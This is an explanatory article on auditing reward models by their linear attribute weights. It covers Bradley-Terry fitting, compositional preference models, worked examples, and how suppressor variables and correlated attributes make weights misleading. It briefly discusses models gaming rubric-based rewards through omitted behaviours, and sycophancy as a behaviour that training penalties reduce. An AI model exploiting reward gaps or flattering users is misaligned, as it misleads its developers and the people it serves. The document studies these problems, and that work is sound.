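# Auditing reward models by their attribute weights: what a linear layer over named attributes shows and what it hides

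## What is a reward model's attribute weight?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers train language models to produce responses that earn a high reward, so whatever raises the reward tends to shape the finished chatbot. Most reward models compute the number with a large neural network that gives no explanation of how it got the result. Some instead score the response on named attributes, such as helpfulness or length, then multiply each score by a coefficient, called the attribute weight, and add up the products. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to check what a reward model rewards, can read these weights in a short table, but it is not obvious how much they establish.

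### From comparisons to a reward

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text, but its developers also want it to answer requests well. For many requests, such as those for a kind explanation or a good poem, no program can check whether the answer is good. People can still compare two answers, which they find far easier than writing a good one themselves. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for using these comparisons. Developers collect prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred, and fit a reward model to the labels. The reward model then scores responses in place of people, while a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

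The step from labels to numbers relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = e^R, where R is the reward, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected). A pair's loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

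Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward matter. Adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, so a reward of 3.7 means nothing unless it is compared with another reward.

### Why a single score worries auditors

A label records which response won but not why. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model therefore has to rely on patterns across many comparisons. If most winning responses are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even on prompts where they are irrelevant. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the same subject, lists what ends up in the single reward score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, plus the annotator's culture and the annotation interface.

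The labels alone do not determine what the score rewards. Christian, Kirk and colleagues took ten openly available reward models and scored every token in their vocabularies (words and fragments of words) as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's language model Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love". Another from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but built on Meta's Llama, gave them to variants of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings, and the same difference appeared.

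An auditor also cannot assume the direction of a known bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five single-score reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded. An older model did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but it picked the correct answer at a high rate when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for long answers, showed the opposite bias and sometimes gave a short wrong answer more reward than a long correct one. All five models also gave more reward to a wrong answer stated flatly than to the same answer with a hedge. Each finding required a purpose-built data set because the scores alone would not have shown it.

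Splitting a reward into named attributes is appealing because a reader can see what contributes to a score and adjust it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that owes 40% of its score to helpfulness and 60% to length. A reader would suspect that the model favours long answers, and could reduce length's contribution.

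### Scorers and an aggregator

An ordinary reward model also ends in a weighted sum. In the default design that Lambert describes, the network condenses the prompt and response into a long list of internal numbers, and a small linear layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Anyone with the model can print those weights, but a reader can't interpret them because the numbers they multiply have no names.

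The two-stage design supplies the names. A scorer, which may be a prompted language model, a trained output of a network or a human, gives the response a number on each of C attributes: r_1 for helpfulness, say, r_2 for factuality, and so on to r_C. An aggregator combines these attribute scores into one reward. When the aggregator is linear, it computes

R = λ_1 r_1 + λ_2 r_2 + … + λ_C r_C = Σ λ_c r_c,

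and λ_c is the weight of attribute c. The product λ_c r_c is that attribute's contribution to the reward of one response. Subtracting one response's contributions from another's divides up the lead between them in the same way.

A developer can set the weights by hand, but usually fits them to preference labels by putting the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) did this with about a dozen attributes in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. For each labelled pair, they subtracted one response's attribute scores from the other's, then ran a logistic regression to predict the winner from the differences. Reward models with several named outputs are now in production alongside single-score ones. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing reward models, lists Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, whose head has several dimensions,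 and Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM, whose weights vary with the prompt.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a much larger version in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, and used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments. Each of three language models separately scored candidate responses on these 89 items, then ranked the same responses after being given the constitution. The weights are the 89 coefficients that best reproduce about 800 of these rankings, under an extension of Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings.

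### A toy model with two attributes

Two attributes are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a language model score helpfulness from 1 to 10, let a few lines of code count words, and suppose the fitted aggregator is

R = 0.4 × helpfulness + 0.004 × words.

Response A has a helpfulness score of 8 and is 150 words long, so its reward is 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8. Response B has a helpfulness score of 7 and is 350 words long, so its reward is 2.8 + 1.4 = 4.2. B's reward is 0.4 higher, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers B is σ(0.4), or about 60%. B gets the higher reward despite being less helpful because its extra length adds 0.8, which outweighs the 0.4 it loses on helpfulness.

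Read carelessly, the two weights hide this. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and length a weight of 0.004, a hundred times smaller, but only because one unit of length is a single word. The usual remedy is to standardise the scores: subtract the attribute's average over the training data and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. Every attribute score then has mean 0 and variance 1, and each weight gives the change in reward for a rise of one standard deviation with the other scores held fixed. If helpfulness in the toy data averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and length averages 200 words with a standard deviation of 100, the same model becomes

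R = 0.8 × (standardised helpfulness) + 0.4 × (standardised length).

The rewards of A and B drop to 0.6 and 1.0, but their difference is still 0.4, so the predictions stay the same. The ratio of the weights changes, and helpfulness now has twice the weight of length. Each weight also gives its attribute's effect on the odds of winning. One standard deviation more helpfulness multiplies the odds by e^0.8, about 2.2, and one standard deviation more length multiplies them by e^0.4, about 1.5.

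But standardised weights depend on the responses used to standardise the scores. If the training responses had varied in length by only 50 words, the same formula would have had a standardised length weight of 0.2. An auditor comparing two tables needs to know which data set the scores were standardised on.

### Best-of-n

A reward model can steer a language model's output even when the language model gets no further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Lambert distinguishes this from rejection sampling, which selects responses the same way and then trains the language model on them. Researchers like best-of-n because it shows how a reward affects output without the many design choices of reinforcement learning, and Go and colleagues use it as a substitute for full training.

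With two more candidates, the toy model shows how the pull works. All figures below use standardised scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Words | Contribution of helpfulness | Contribution of length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 150 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 7 | 350 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 9 | 100 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 6 | 500 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The procedure returns B when choosing between A and B. When choosing among all four responses, it returns D, which is very long but only average in helpfulness. C, the most helpful, comes third. Length decides the outcome despite having half the weight of helpfulness, because the responses in this pool differ more in length than in helpfulness.

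### Four things a weight table might describe

A natural summary of the toy weights is "This model rewards length half as much as helpfulness." That sentence could describe any of four things, and it could be right about one and wrong about another. An account is faithful when it correctly describes its target, so calling a weight table faithful means little unless we name the target. Each target needs its own test, and the questions below cover them one at a time.

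Target (a) is the arithmetic that turns attribute scores into a reward. An explanation of it is faithful if the weights and scores together reproduce the reward, and for a fixed linear aggregator they reproduce it exactly. This guarantee doesn't cover how the scores were produced. If the helpfulness scorer gave response A an 8 because of its confident tone, the weights and scores would still reproduce the reward.

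Target (b) is how the reward changes when the text changes. Suppose an editor adds a 100-word worked example to response A. Length rises by one standard deviation, which adds 0.4 to the reward through the weight on length. But the edit can also change the helpfulness score. If that score goes from 8 to 9, it adds another 0.4, and the reward rises by 0.8 in total. If the 100 words are padding and the score falls from 8 to 6, the reward drops by 0.4, although the weight on length is positive. The total effect of an edit is Σ λ_c Δr_c, where λ_c is the weight on attribute c and Δr_c is the change in its score. The weights alone don't give Δr_c. A table is faithful to (b) if someone can use it to predict how real edits change the reward.

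What the labellers valued, target (c), is harder to determine because people's ratings do not fully match their stated values. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first reported how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven attributes. People who put a high priority on an attribute favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on the text-based measure of it. Preferences also differed between people, especially over length, so a single fitted weight averages over those differences.

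The labeller can also be a language model. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the constitution discourages sycophancy, the habit of bending an answer towards the user's opinion. But the weight on the sycophancy item was positive when Gemma did the scoring and ranking, near zero with Alibaba's Qwen and negative with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The Gemma weight may well describe how Gemma ranked the responses, but it has the wrong sign as a description of the constitution Gemma was given.

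Target (d) is the behaviour of a language model after training on the reward, and it depends on more than the reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues give the idealised result of such training as

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β R(x, y)) / Z,

where π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies what is already there. If the starting model writes about 200 words whatever the question, a weight on length has almost nothing to act on, while the same weight could transform a model whose answers vary widely. Attributes missing from the table matter as well. Gaebler and colleagues, who trained on the highest-reward response from a fixed pool of candidates, warn that any behaviour their rubric omits could become an outlet for the pressure to score well, and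 they leave open what happens when a model generates fresh responses throughout training and the pressure is stronger.

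## What is the case for reading the weights directly?

Reading the weights works best when the aggregator is linear and applies the same weights to every prompt and response. Two responses with identical attribute scores then get identical rewards, even if their texts differ, because the aggregator has no other input. An auditor can also check any reward by hand.

The same arithmetic lets an auditor work out the effect of an edit in advance, without retraining or sampling anything. If the weight on attribute c changes by δ, the gap in reward between two responses changes by δ times the gap in their scores on c. In the toy model, B beats A when the standardised weight on length, w, is 0.4. A is half a standard deviation shorter than average and B is one and a half longer, so B's lead is 2w − 0.4, and A wins when w is below 0.2. At a weight of zero, C, the most helpful of the four candidates,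 ranks first and D, the longest, ranks last.

Weighted sums are also common in practice. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding or averaging the scores as the default when a language model grades responses against a list of written criteria. But a small addition to the formula can break the guarantee. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four named attributes (length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt) to a reward model, which raised its accuracy on test pairs from 72% to 83%. Their formula also has a term for a neural network's encoding of the text and another that multiplies the encoding by the attributes. In a model like that, the effect of length depends on the rest of the text, so it can't be read from the weight on length alone.

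### Compositional preference models

Go and colleagues introduced the plain version, which uses only named attributes, and called it compositional preference models. They wrote 13 questions about a response, such as whether it is factually correct or gives enough detail. A language model answers each question with a number from 1 to 10, using a fixed prompt that defines both ends of the scale. It answers each question in a separate context, so it has no access to the other scores or to how the aggregator will use them. The fourteenth attribute is length, which a program can count.

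They sampled 20,000 labelled pairs of responses from each of two data sets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, consists of conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP consists of replies to Reddit posts. They standardised the scores on the training data before running the logistic regression on score differences. They also regularised the regression by adding a penalty for large weights, which shrinks the weights on attributes that add little. They chose the type and strength of the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on four fifths of the training data and testing on the remaining fifth.

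They did all this twice, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the scorer and then with Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model from Google. These are the weights for HH-RLHF:

| Attribute | Meaning of a high score | Weight, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight, Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | very helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| enough-detail | very detailed | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| factuality | fully correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
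| readability | very easy to read | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| length | many tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| specificity | very specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| biased | not biased at all | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| relevance | very relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| easy-to-understand | very easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| fail-to-consider-context | takes the context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| too-long | not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
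| repetitive | not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| intent | perfect understanding of the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| fail-to-consider-individual-preferences | takes the user's preferences into account | −0.056 | −0.042 |

In the GPT-3.5 column, raising a response's helpfulness score by one standard deviation multiplies its odds of winning by e^0.246, or about 1.28, if the other 13 scores stay the same. Go and colleagues conclude that the model mainly rewards general helpfulness and also rewards detail and factual correctness. In a post about the work, they add that they expect the aggregator's small size to make it less able to fit accidental patterns in the preference data and harder for a language model to game. The aggregator has little more than a dozen parameters, while a conventional reward model built on Flan-T5-XL has about 3 billion.

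### One pair, worked by hand

The paper includes some attribute scores from GPT-3.5, so readers can redo part of the calculation. In one example, a user asks what they can create with Java. One response is a sentence explaining that Java is a programming language for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots".

| Attribute | Score, full sentence | Score, "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Contribution to the lead |
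|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.00 |
| enough-detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| fail-to-consider-context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.10 |

These five contributions give the full sentence a lead of 0.93, which on its own would mean a 72% chance of winning. Factuality accounts for almost half of that lead. Helpfulness has the largest weight in the table but contributes less than half as much as factuality, because the two responses differ by only 0.7 standard deviations on helpfulness and by more than 2 on factuality.

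The paper does not print the other nine scores, so the total lead is unknown, but their weights limit how much they could change the result. The absolute values of these weights add up to 0.515, so "Robots" would need a weighted average advantage of 1.8 standard deviations across the nine attributes to tie. Length, which has the largest of these weights, favours the full sentence. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident about the winner.

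The deciding attribute changes from pair to pair. When a user asks why Lucifer is called the morning star, a one-sentence answer beats the single word "angel" mainly on detail (0.58), followed by helpfulness (0.52) and factuality (0.32). The weights are the same as in the Java example, and only the gaps between the scores have changed. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* finds that even when the weights are equal and a grader correctly separates good from bad on every criterion, the criteria with wider margins count for more. A weight table therefore can't show which attribute decides most comparisons unless it also lists the typical gaps.

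### Editing a weight

An auditor who finds an unwanted weight can change it. Gaebler and colleagues found a positive weight on sycophancy when Gemma did the scoring and ranking. To change it, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for two rubric items, bending towards the user's opinion and bending away from it to look independent. They then trained models on the responses with the highest edited reward and had them rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. A heavier penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three language models. This held even for written arguments, although the training texts were all poems and mathematical solutions.

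Gaebler and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to the scorer. Editing a weight changes how much a score counts but doesn't correct the score. If the scorer mistakenly gives the more sycophantic of two responses the lower sycophancy score, a heavier penalty helps the more sycophantic one.

A developer can also rule out weights with the wrong sign before fitting. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a second version in which desirable behaviours could not get negative weights and undesirable ones could not get positive weights. They exempted two items on political argument, where neither direction is plainly right. For the other items, the preference data determined only how much each behaviour counted. The results were similar to those of the first version.

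The aggregator's narrow input can also protect against biased preference labels. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues corrupted preference labels for job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models trained with them, while the rubric-based rewards passed on very little. One rubric item records whether a response treats people differently by demographic group, but no item records which group benefits, so the aggregator could not directly reward stereotyped recommendations. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that the bias could still enter through other items that correlate with such recommendations.

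### Where a reader of the table can go wrong

For five of the 14 attributes in Go and colleagues' table, the name describes the opposite of what a high score means. The largest positive weight in the Flan-T5 column, 0.420, is on an attribute named for failing to consider the context, but a high score means that the response does take the context into account, so the weight is sensible. Both versions of the model also have a negative weight on fail-to-consider-individual-preferences, where a high score means that the response does consider the user's preferences. With the other scores held fixed, they therefore give slightly less reward to responses that score higher for considering those preferences. This problem is harder to notice because the name makes the negative weight look like a reasonable penalty.

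The wording could also confuse a scorer. The question in the prompt is whether the reply "fails to consider" the context, but failure gets a low score. GPT-3.5 appears to have followed the scale, since the full sentence about Java scored 2.117 and "Robots" scored −0.239. Gaebler and colleagues avoid this problem with a rule that a higher score always means more of the named behaviour. For example, their rubric lists overly harsh and overly soft feedback as separate items rather than as two ends of one scale.

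A more serious difficulty is that the weights depend on the scorer, even when the labels, questions and fitting method stay the same. Between the two columns, which differ only in the scorer, the weight on readability goes from 0.184 to −0.120. One standard deviation more readability raises a response's odds of winning by 20% with one scorer and lowers them by 11% with the other. Helpfulness drops from first place to ninth, while fail-to-consider-context rises from tenth to first.

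Despite these differences, Go and colleagues judge the orders "generally consistent, except for a few features". The table partly supports this. Enough-detail, factuality and specificity have the same rank and similar weights in both columns. But the rank correlation between the full columns is only 0.27, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Leaving out helpfulness, readability and fail-to-consider-context raises it to 0.71, so most of the disagreement comes from those three attributes. However, they include the largest weight in each column, which a reader looks at first. The table also has no error bars, so the order of the smallest weights may mean nothing.

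Each column gives the exact weights its own model uses. But the two columns can't both be right about what the labellers valued, because the labellers made one set of choices and the columns disagree about whether readability helped. The scorers may have measured different things under the same name. Most of the attribute scores also correlate positively with each other, so fitting can shift weight from one attribute to another.

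A small weight can also belong to a very informative attribute. Go and colleagues tested this by varying the number of attributes in the Flan-T5 version, starting with helpfulness and adding the others roughly in order of weight. They used each version to pick the best of 16 responses (best-of-n sampling) and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare the pick with a random response from the same 16. The win rate is how often Claude 2 preferred the pick.

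| Attributes used | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness only) | 0.707 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.754 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.037 |
| 14 | 0.742 | 0.034 |

Helpfulness alone reaches 0.707, keeping 86% of the full model's advantage over a coin flip, although its weight in the full fit is only 0.037. A conventional reward model trained on the same base model and data reached 0.588. The differences between the rows are about the size of the standard errors, so the experiment can't establish that 6 attributes beat 14, or even that 14 beat one. But the result for helpfulness alone makes it unsafe to conclude from its small weight that it hardly matters. The weight measures what helpfulness adds once the other 13 scores are known, and those scores may already contain most of the same information.

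### Weights as an account of preferences

In their post, Go and colleagues describe a coefficient as an attribute's "salience (effect size)" for a preference judgement. This is a claim about the people who gave the labels, and others have made similar claims from similar fits. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a logistic regression on votes from a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The coefficients are 0.2381 for answer length and 0.0290 for markdown headers, and it presents them as the "individual impact" of each feature. Because the votes are real human choices, this is one of the better cases for reading coefficients this way. But each coefficient is still an association after adjustment for the other features in the regression, and a feature that LMArena left out could account for part of it.

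The reading is much weaker in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, by Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025). They combined scores from ten prompted language models, each judging one quality, by fitting a curve to each score and adding up the results. This readable model explained 57.5% of the variance in the preference scores, almost as much as the 57.8% explained by a small neural network. From the fitted curves they drew a ranking of what "humans value most", with truthfulness near the top and harmlessness near the bottom. But the preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, rather than from humans. The ranking also uses one minus the p-value, which reflects the strength of the evidence that a judge's score has any effect, not the size of that effect, so a tiny effect can rank first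 if there are enough data.

A more direct test is to let people correct the weights inferred about them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model propose ten named dimensions for a type of choice, such as how private an action is or how emotional a film is. After each choice, their program displayed in plain words what it would infer about the participant's preferences. The participant could remove an inference or change its strength, and the final fit pulled the weights towards the corrected version. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the corrections improved predictions of choices not used in the fit. People could evidently recognise some errors in the weights that described them.

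Those experiments did not cover chatbot responses, where a short list of names may leave out more. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to encode each text numerically, then measured how much of the variation between options their named dimensions captured. The dimensions captured about 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines, but 6% for chatbot responses, even with 15 dimensions.

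## What do the sign and size of a weight mean when attributes are correlated?

A weight describes how the reward changes when one attribute score changes and the others stay fixed, but real edits usually change several scores at once. A writer who adds detail to a response also makes it longer, and perhaps more specific and harder to read. When scores move together, an attribute can have a negative weight even though edits that increase it raise the reward. An attribute that the labellers never cared about can also have a large weight.

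### From one score to one edit

The total effect of an edit is the reward of the edited text x′ minus that of the original text x:

R(x′) − R(x) = Σ λ_c r_c(x′) − Σ λ_c r_c(x) = Σ λ_c Δr_c.

The total effect equals a single weight λ_j only if the edit raises r_j by one unit and moves nothing else. If every other score r_c moves by g_c for each unit of r_j, the total effect per unit of r_j is

λ_j + Σ_{c≠j} λ_c g_c.

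The second term can be larger than the first and have the opposite sign. A weight table contains the λs but none of the gs, which depend on the scorers and on how the writer makes the edit.

The weights that Go and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's scores show how much this can matter. Enough-detail has a weight of 0.235. Suppose an edit raises the detail score and length by one standard deviation each, raises specificity by half a standard deviation, and lowers readability by half a standard deviation. Its total effect is 0.235 + 0.101 + 0.047 − 0.092 = 0.291. If the writer adds the same detail in dense jargon, so that readability falls by two standard deviations and the other changes stay the same, the total effect is only 0.015.

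### A penalty on verbosity that doesn't penalise length

The sign of a weight can mislead even when the fit is perfect. Let s be the real quality of a response and d its length, each with variance 1 and independent of the other. Labellers care only about quality, and prefer A to B with probability σ(s_A − s_B). The helpfulness scorer, however, gives some credit for length, so its score is h = s + d. A verbosity scorer measures length alone: v = d. The aggregator receives only h and v, so the reward is

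R = λ_h h + λ_v v = λ_h s + (λ_h + λ_v) d.

The reward model matches the labellers only if the coefficient on s is 1 and the coefficient on d is 0. Only weights of +1 on helpfulness and −1 on verbosity give these coefficients.

| Response | Quality s | Length d | Helpfulness score h | Verbosity score v | Reward h − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, poor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| short, good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
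| long, poor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| long, good | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Lengthening a response by one unit raises both the helpfulness and verbosity scores by 1, so the reward changes by 1 − 1 = 0. The two good responses in the table therefore get the same reward, as do the two poor ones. But someone who read only the weights would report a penalty on verbosity as strong as the reward for helpfulness. The verbosity score gets its weight because it subtracts the part of the helpfulness score that comes from length. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

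Suppressors also occur in models other than reward models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good diagnostic model has to adjust for age. Age therefore gets a weight, although older people are no more likely to have the disease.

If an auditor misreads a suppressor as an unfair penalty on verbosity and sets its weight to zero, the reward becomes h = s + d, which increases as much with length as with quality.

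The sign can also mislead when labellers care about length. Suppose they value each unit of length d at β, so the ideal reward is s + βd. In terms of the helpfulness score h and the verbosity score v, this is h + (β − 1)v. The weight on verbosity is therefore negative whenever an extra unit of length adds less to the ideal reward than to the helpfulness score. With β = 0.3, the weight is −0.7, even though each extra unit of length raises the reward by 0.3.

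### The pattern

A correction for this problem comes from neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers to tell from many simultaneous measurements what a person is doing or seeing. Some then read the classifier's weights as a map of the brain areas involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this reading can be badly wrong. Weights describe how to extract a signal from the measurements, not which measurements contain it. They point out that if two measurements both get non-zero weights, it follows only that at least one of them contains the signal.

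Their remedy reverses the direction of the model. Subtract the averages from the attribute scores, collect the scores in a vector r and the weights in a vector λ, and write the reward as R = λᵀr. Then look for a vector a that expresses the scores in terms of the reward:

r = aR + ε, where ε is uncorrelated with R.

Multiplying both sides by R and averaging over the data gives Cov(r, R) = a Var(R). Since R is itself a weighted sum of the scores, Cov(r, R) = Mλ, where M is the covariance matrix of the scores. So

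a = Mλ / Var(R).

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues call the vector a the activation pattern. Dividing by Var(R) rescales every entry equally, so we can compare attributes using only Mλ, which gives the covariance of each attribute score with the reward.

In the verbosity example, h has variance 2, v has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern is

- for helpfulness, 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1;
- for verbosity, 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

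When labellers like length slightly (β = 0.3, with weights of 1 and −0.7), the entry for verbosity is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This is positive, as it should be, so the apparent penalty disappears.

If the scores are uncorrelated, M is diagonal and each entry of the pattern is the weight times that score's variance, so an auditor can read the weights directly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues note that brain data hardly ever meet this condition. Most of the scores in Go and colleagues' data correlate positively, so they don't meet it either.

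The Flan-T5 version has a weight of −0.120 on readability. With standardised scores, the pattern entry for readability is −0.120 plus the sum of the other 13 weights, each multiplied by its attribute's correlation with readability. Those 13 weights sum to 1.433, so if readability were equally correlated with all 13 attributes, a correlation above 0.084 would make the entry positive. Responses with higher readability scores could therefore easily earn more reward on average, despite the negative weight.

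The pattern does not show how an edit changes the score, though. Suppose better answers also tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5 between s and d. The best weights are still +1 and −1, and padding a response still doesn't change its score. But the pattern's entry for verbosity is now 0.5, because long responses are more often good. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't separate processes that occur together. To learn how length affects the score, an auditor has to lengthen some responses and score them again.

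### Suppressors in data with a known answer

Researchers test this problem on simulated data because they can't be certain which inputs carry the signal in real data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues simulated two measurements, only one of which differed between two experimental conditions. The best linear classifier gave the uninformative measurement a positive weight twice as large as the informative one's. That weight raised the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

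Part of that factor of two comes from the units. The uninformative measurement varies much less than the other, and after standardising, its weight is less than half the other's. In a least-squares fit with two standardised attributes, a pure suppressor always has a smaller weight than the attribute it corrects. With more attributes, a suppressor can have the largest weight. Suppose length inflates five quality scores by one unit each, and labellers value the five qualities equally. The best weights are then +1 on each quality score and −5 on verbosity, or 1.41 and −5 after standardising, so verbosity has the largest weight even though labellers don't care about it.

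A bigger simulation used 64 measurements arranged in a grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, an irrelevant distractor 60%, and random noise the rest. Across 100 generated data sets, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true map of the signal, while patterns computed from fitted weights reached 0.96 to 0.99. Every set of weights had large values in a corner of the grid that contained the distractor and no signal.

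Later work extended the result to explainable AI (XAI) methods, which people use to explain more complex models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of them on similar grids, scoring how well each ranked signal-carrying pixels above the others (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Even with a strong signal, three popular methods levelled off at about 0.6, while the pattern and closely related methods came near 1. *EXACT* (2024), which presents a platform for such tests, reports that explanation methods also highlighted suppressors on an image benchmark with spatially smoothed noise.

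Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) found in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that additive models, which fit a separate curve to each variable and add up the results, assign importance to suppressors just as linear models do. They generalised the pattern to cover these models. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) did something similar for neural networks by fitting a linear model around one input at a time and converting its weights into a local pattern.

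These experiments show that suppressors can mislead a reader, but the experimenters put the suppressors in the data themselves. Wilming, Budding and colleagues say the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. An auditor of a reward model can at least check for the main warning sign, an attribute whose weight and pattern entry have different signs.

### Are linear models easy to interpret?

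The usual argument for simple models is that a reader can see what each input does. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, reports the argument that additive models make each input's influence easy to understand and plot because they ignore interactions between inputs. This argument also applies to weight tables, because *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes linear models and scoring systems as additive models.

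Wilming, Budding and colleagues say suppressors show that linear models are not easy to interpret. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can interpret even the simplest trained model unambiguously without knowing the causal structure of its training data. They add that people who call a model interpretable rarely state which interpretations they have in mind.

Even when attributes are correlated, the weights still correctly describe how the model calculates the reward. In the verbosity example, if the verbosity score rises by 1 and the helpfulness score stays the same, the reward falls by exactly 1. This is useful if, for example, a software fault makes the verbosity scorer return scores that are 1 too high for some responses, because an engineer can calculate the resulting error in the reward from the weight alone.

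The critics answer that this never happens when someone lengthens a response. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, in which the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and question what it would mean to say that such a model "uses" the suppressor.

Both sides are right about the example, because the defenders are talking about the score v and the critics about the length d. Changing v alone changes the reward, but changing the length of the text changes both v and h, and the reward stays the same. Of the four targets set out earlier, the defenders are describing the aggregator's arithmetic (a), while the critics are concerned with what happens when the text changes (b) or with what the labellers valued (c).

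The same division arises in practice in brain research. An interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate has to extract a signal as accurately as possible, and the weights matter for that. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal comes from, and a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut tissue that has nothing to do with it.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues raise the same issue for a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using information about sex, or it may be subtracting the influence of sex from its other inputs, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

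The critics propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with what the model predicts. By that standard the verbosity score is unimportant, yet deleting it would create a reward for length. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence the output can help with debugging. The pattern can't replace the weights for anyone about to change an aggregator.

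### How large is a large weight?

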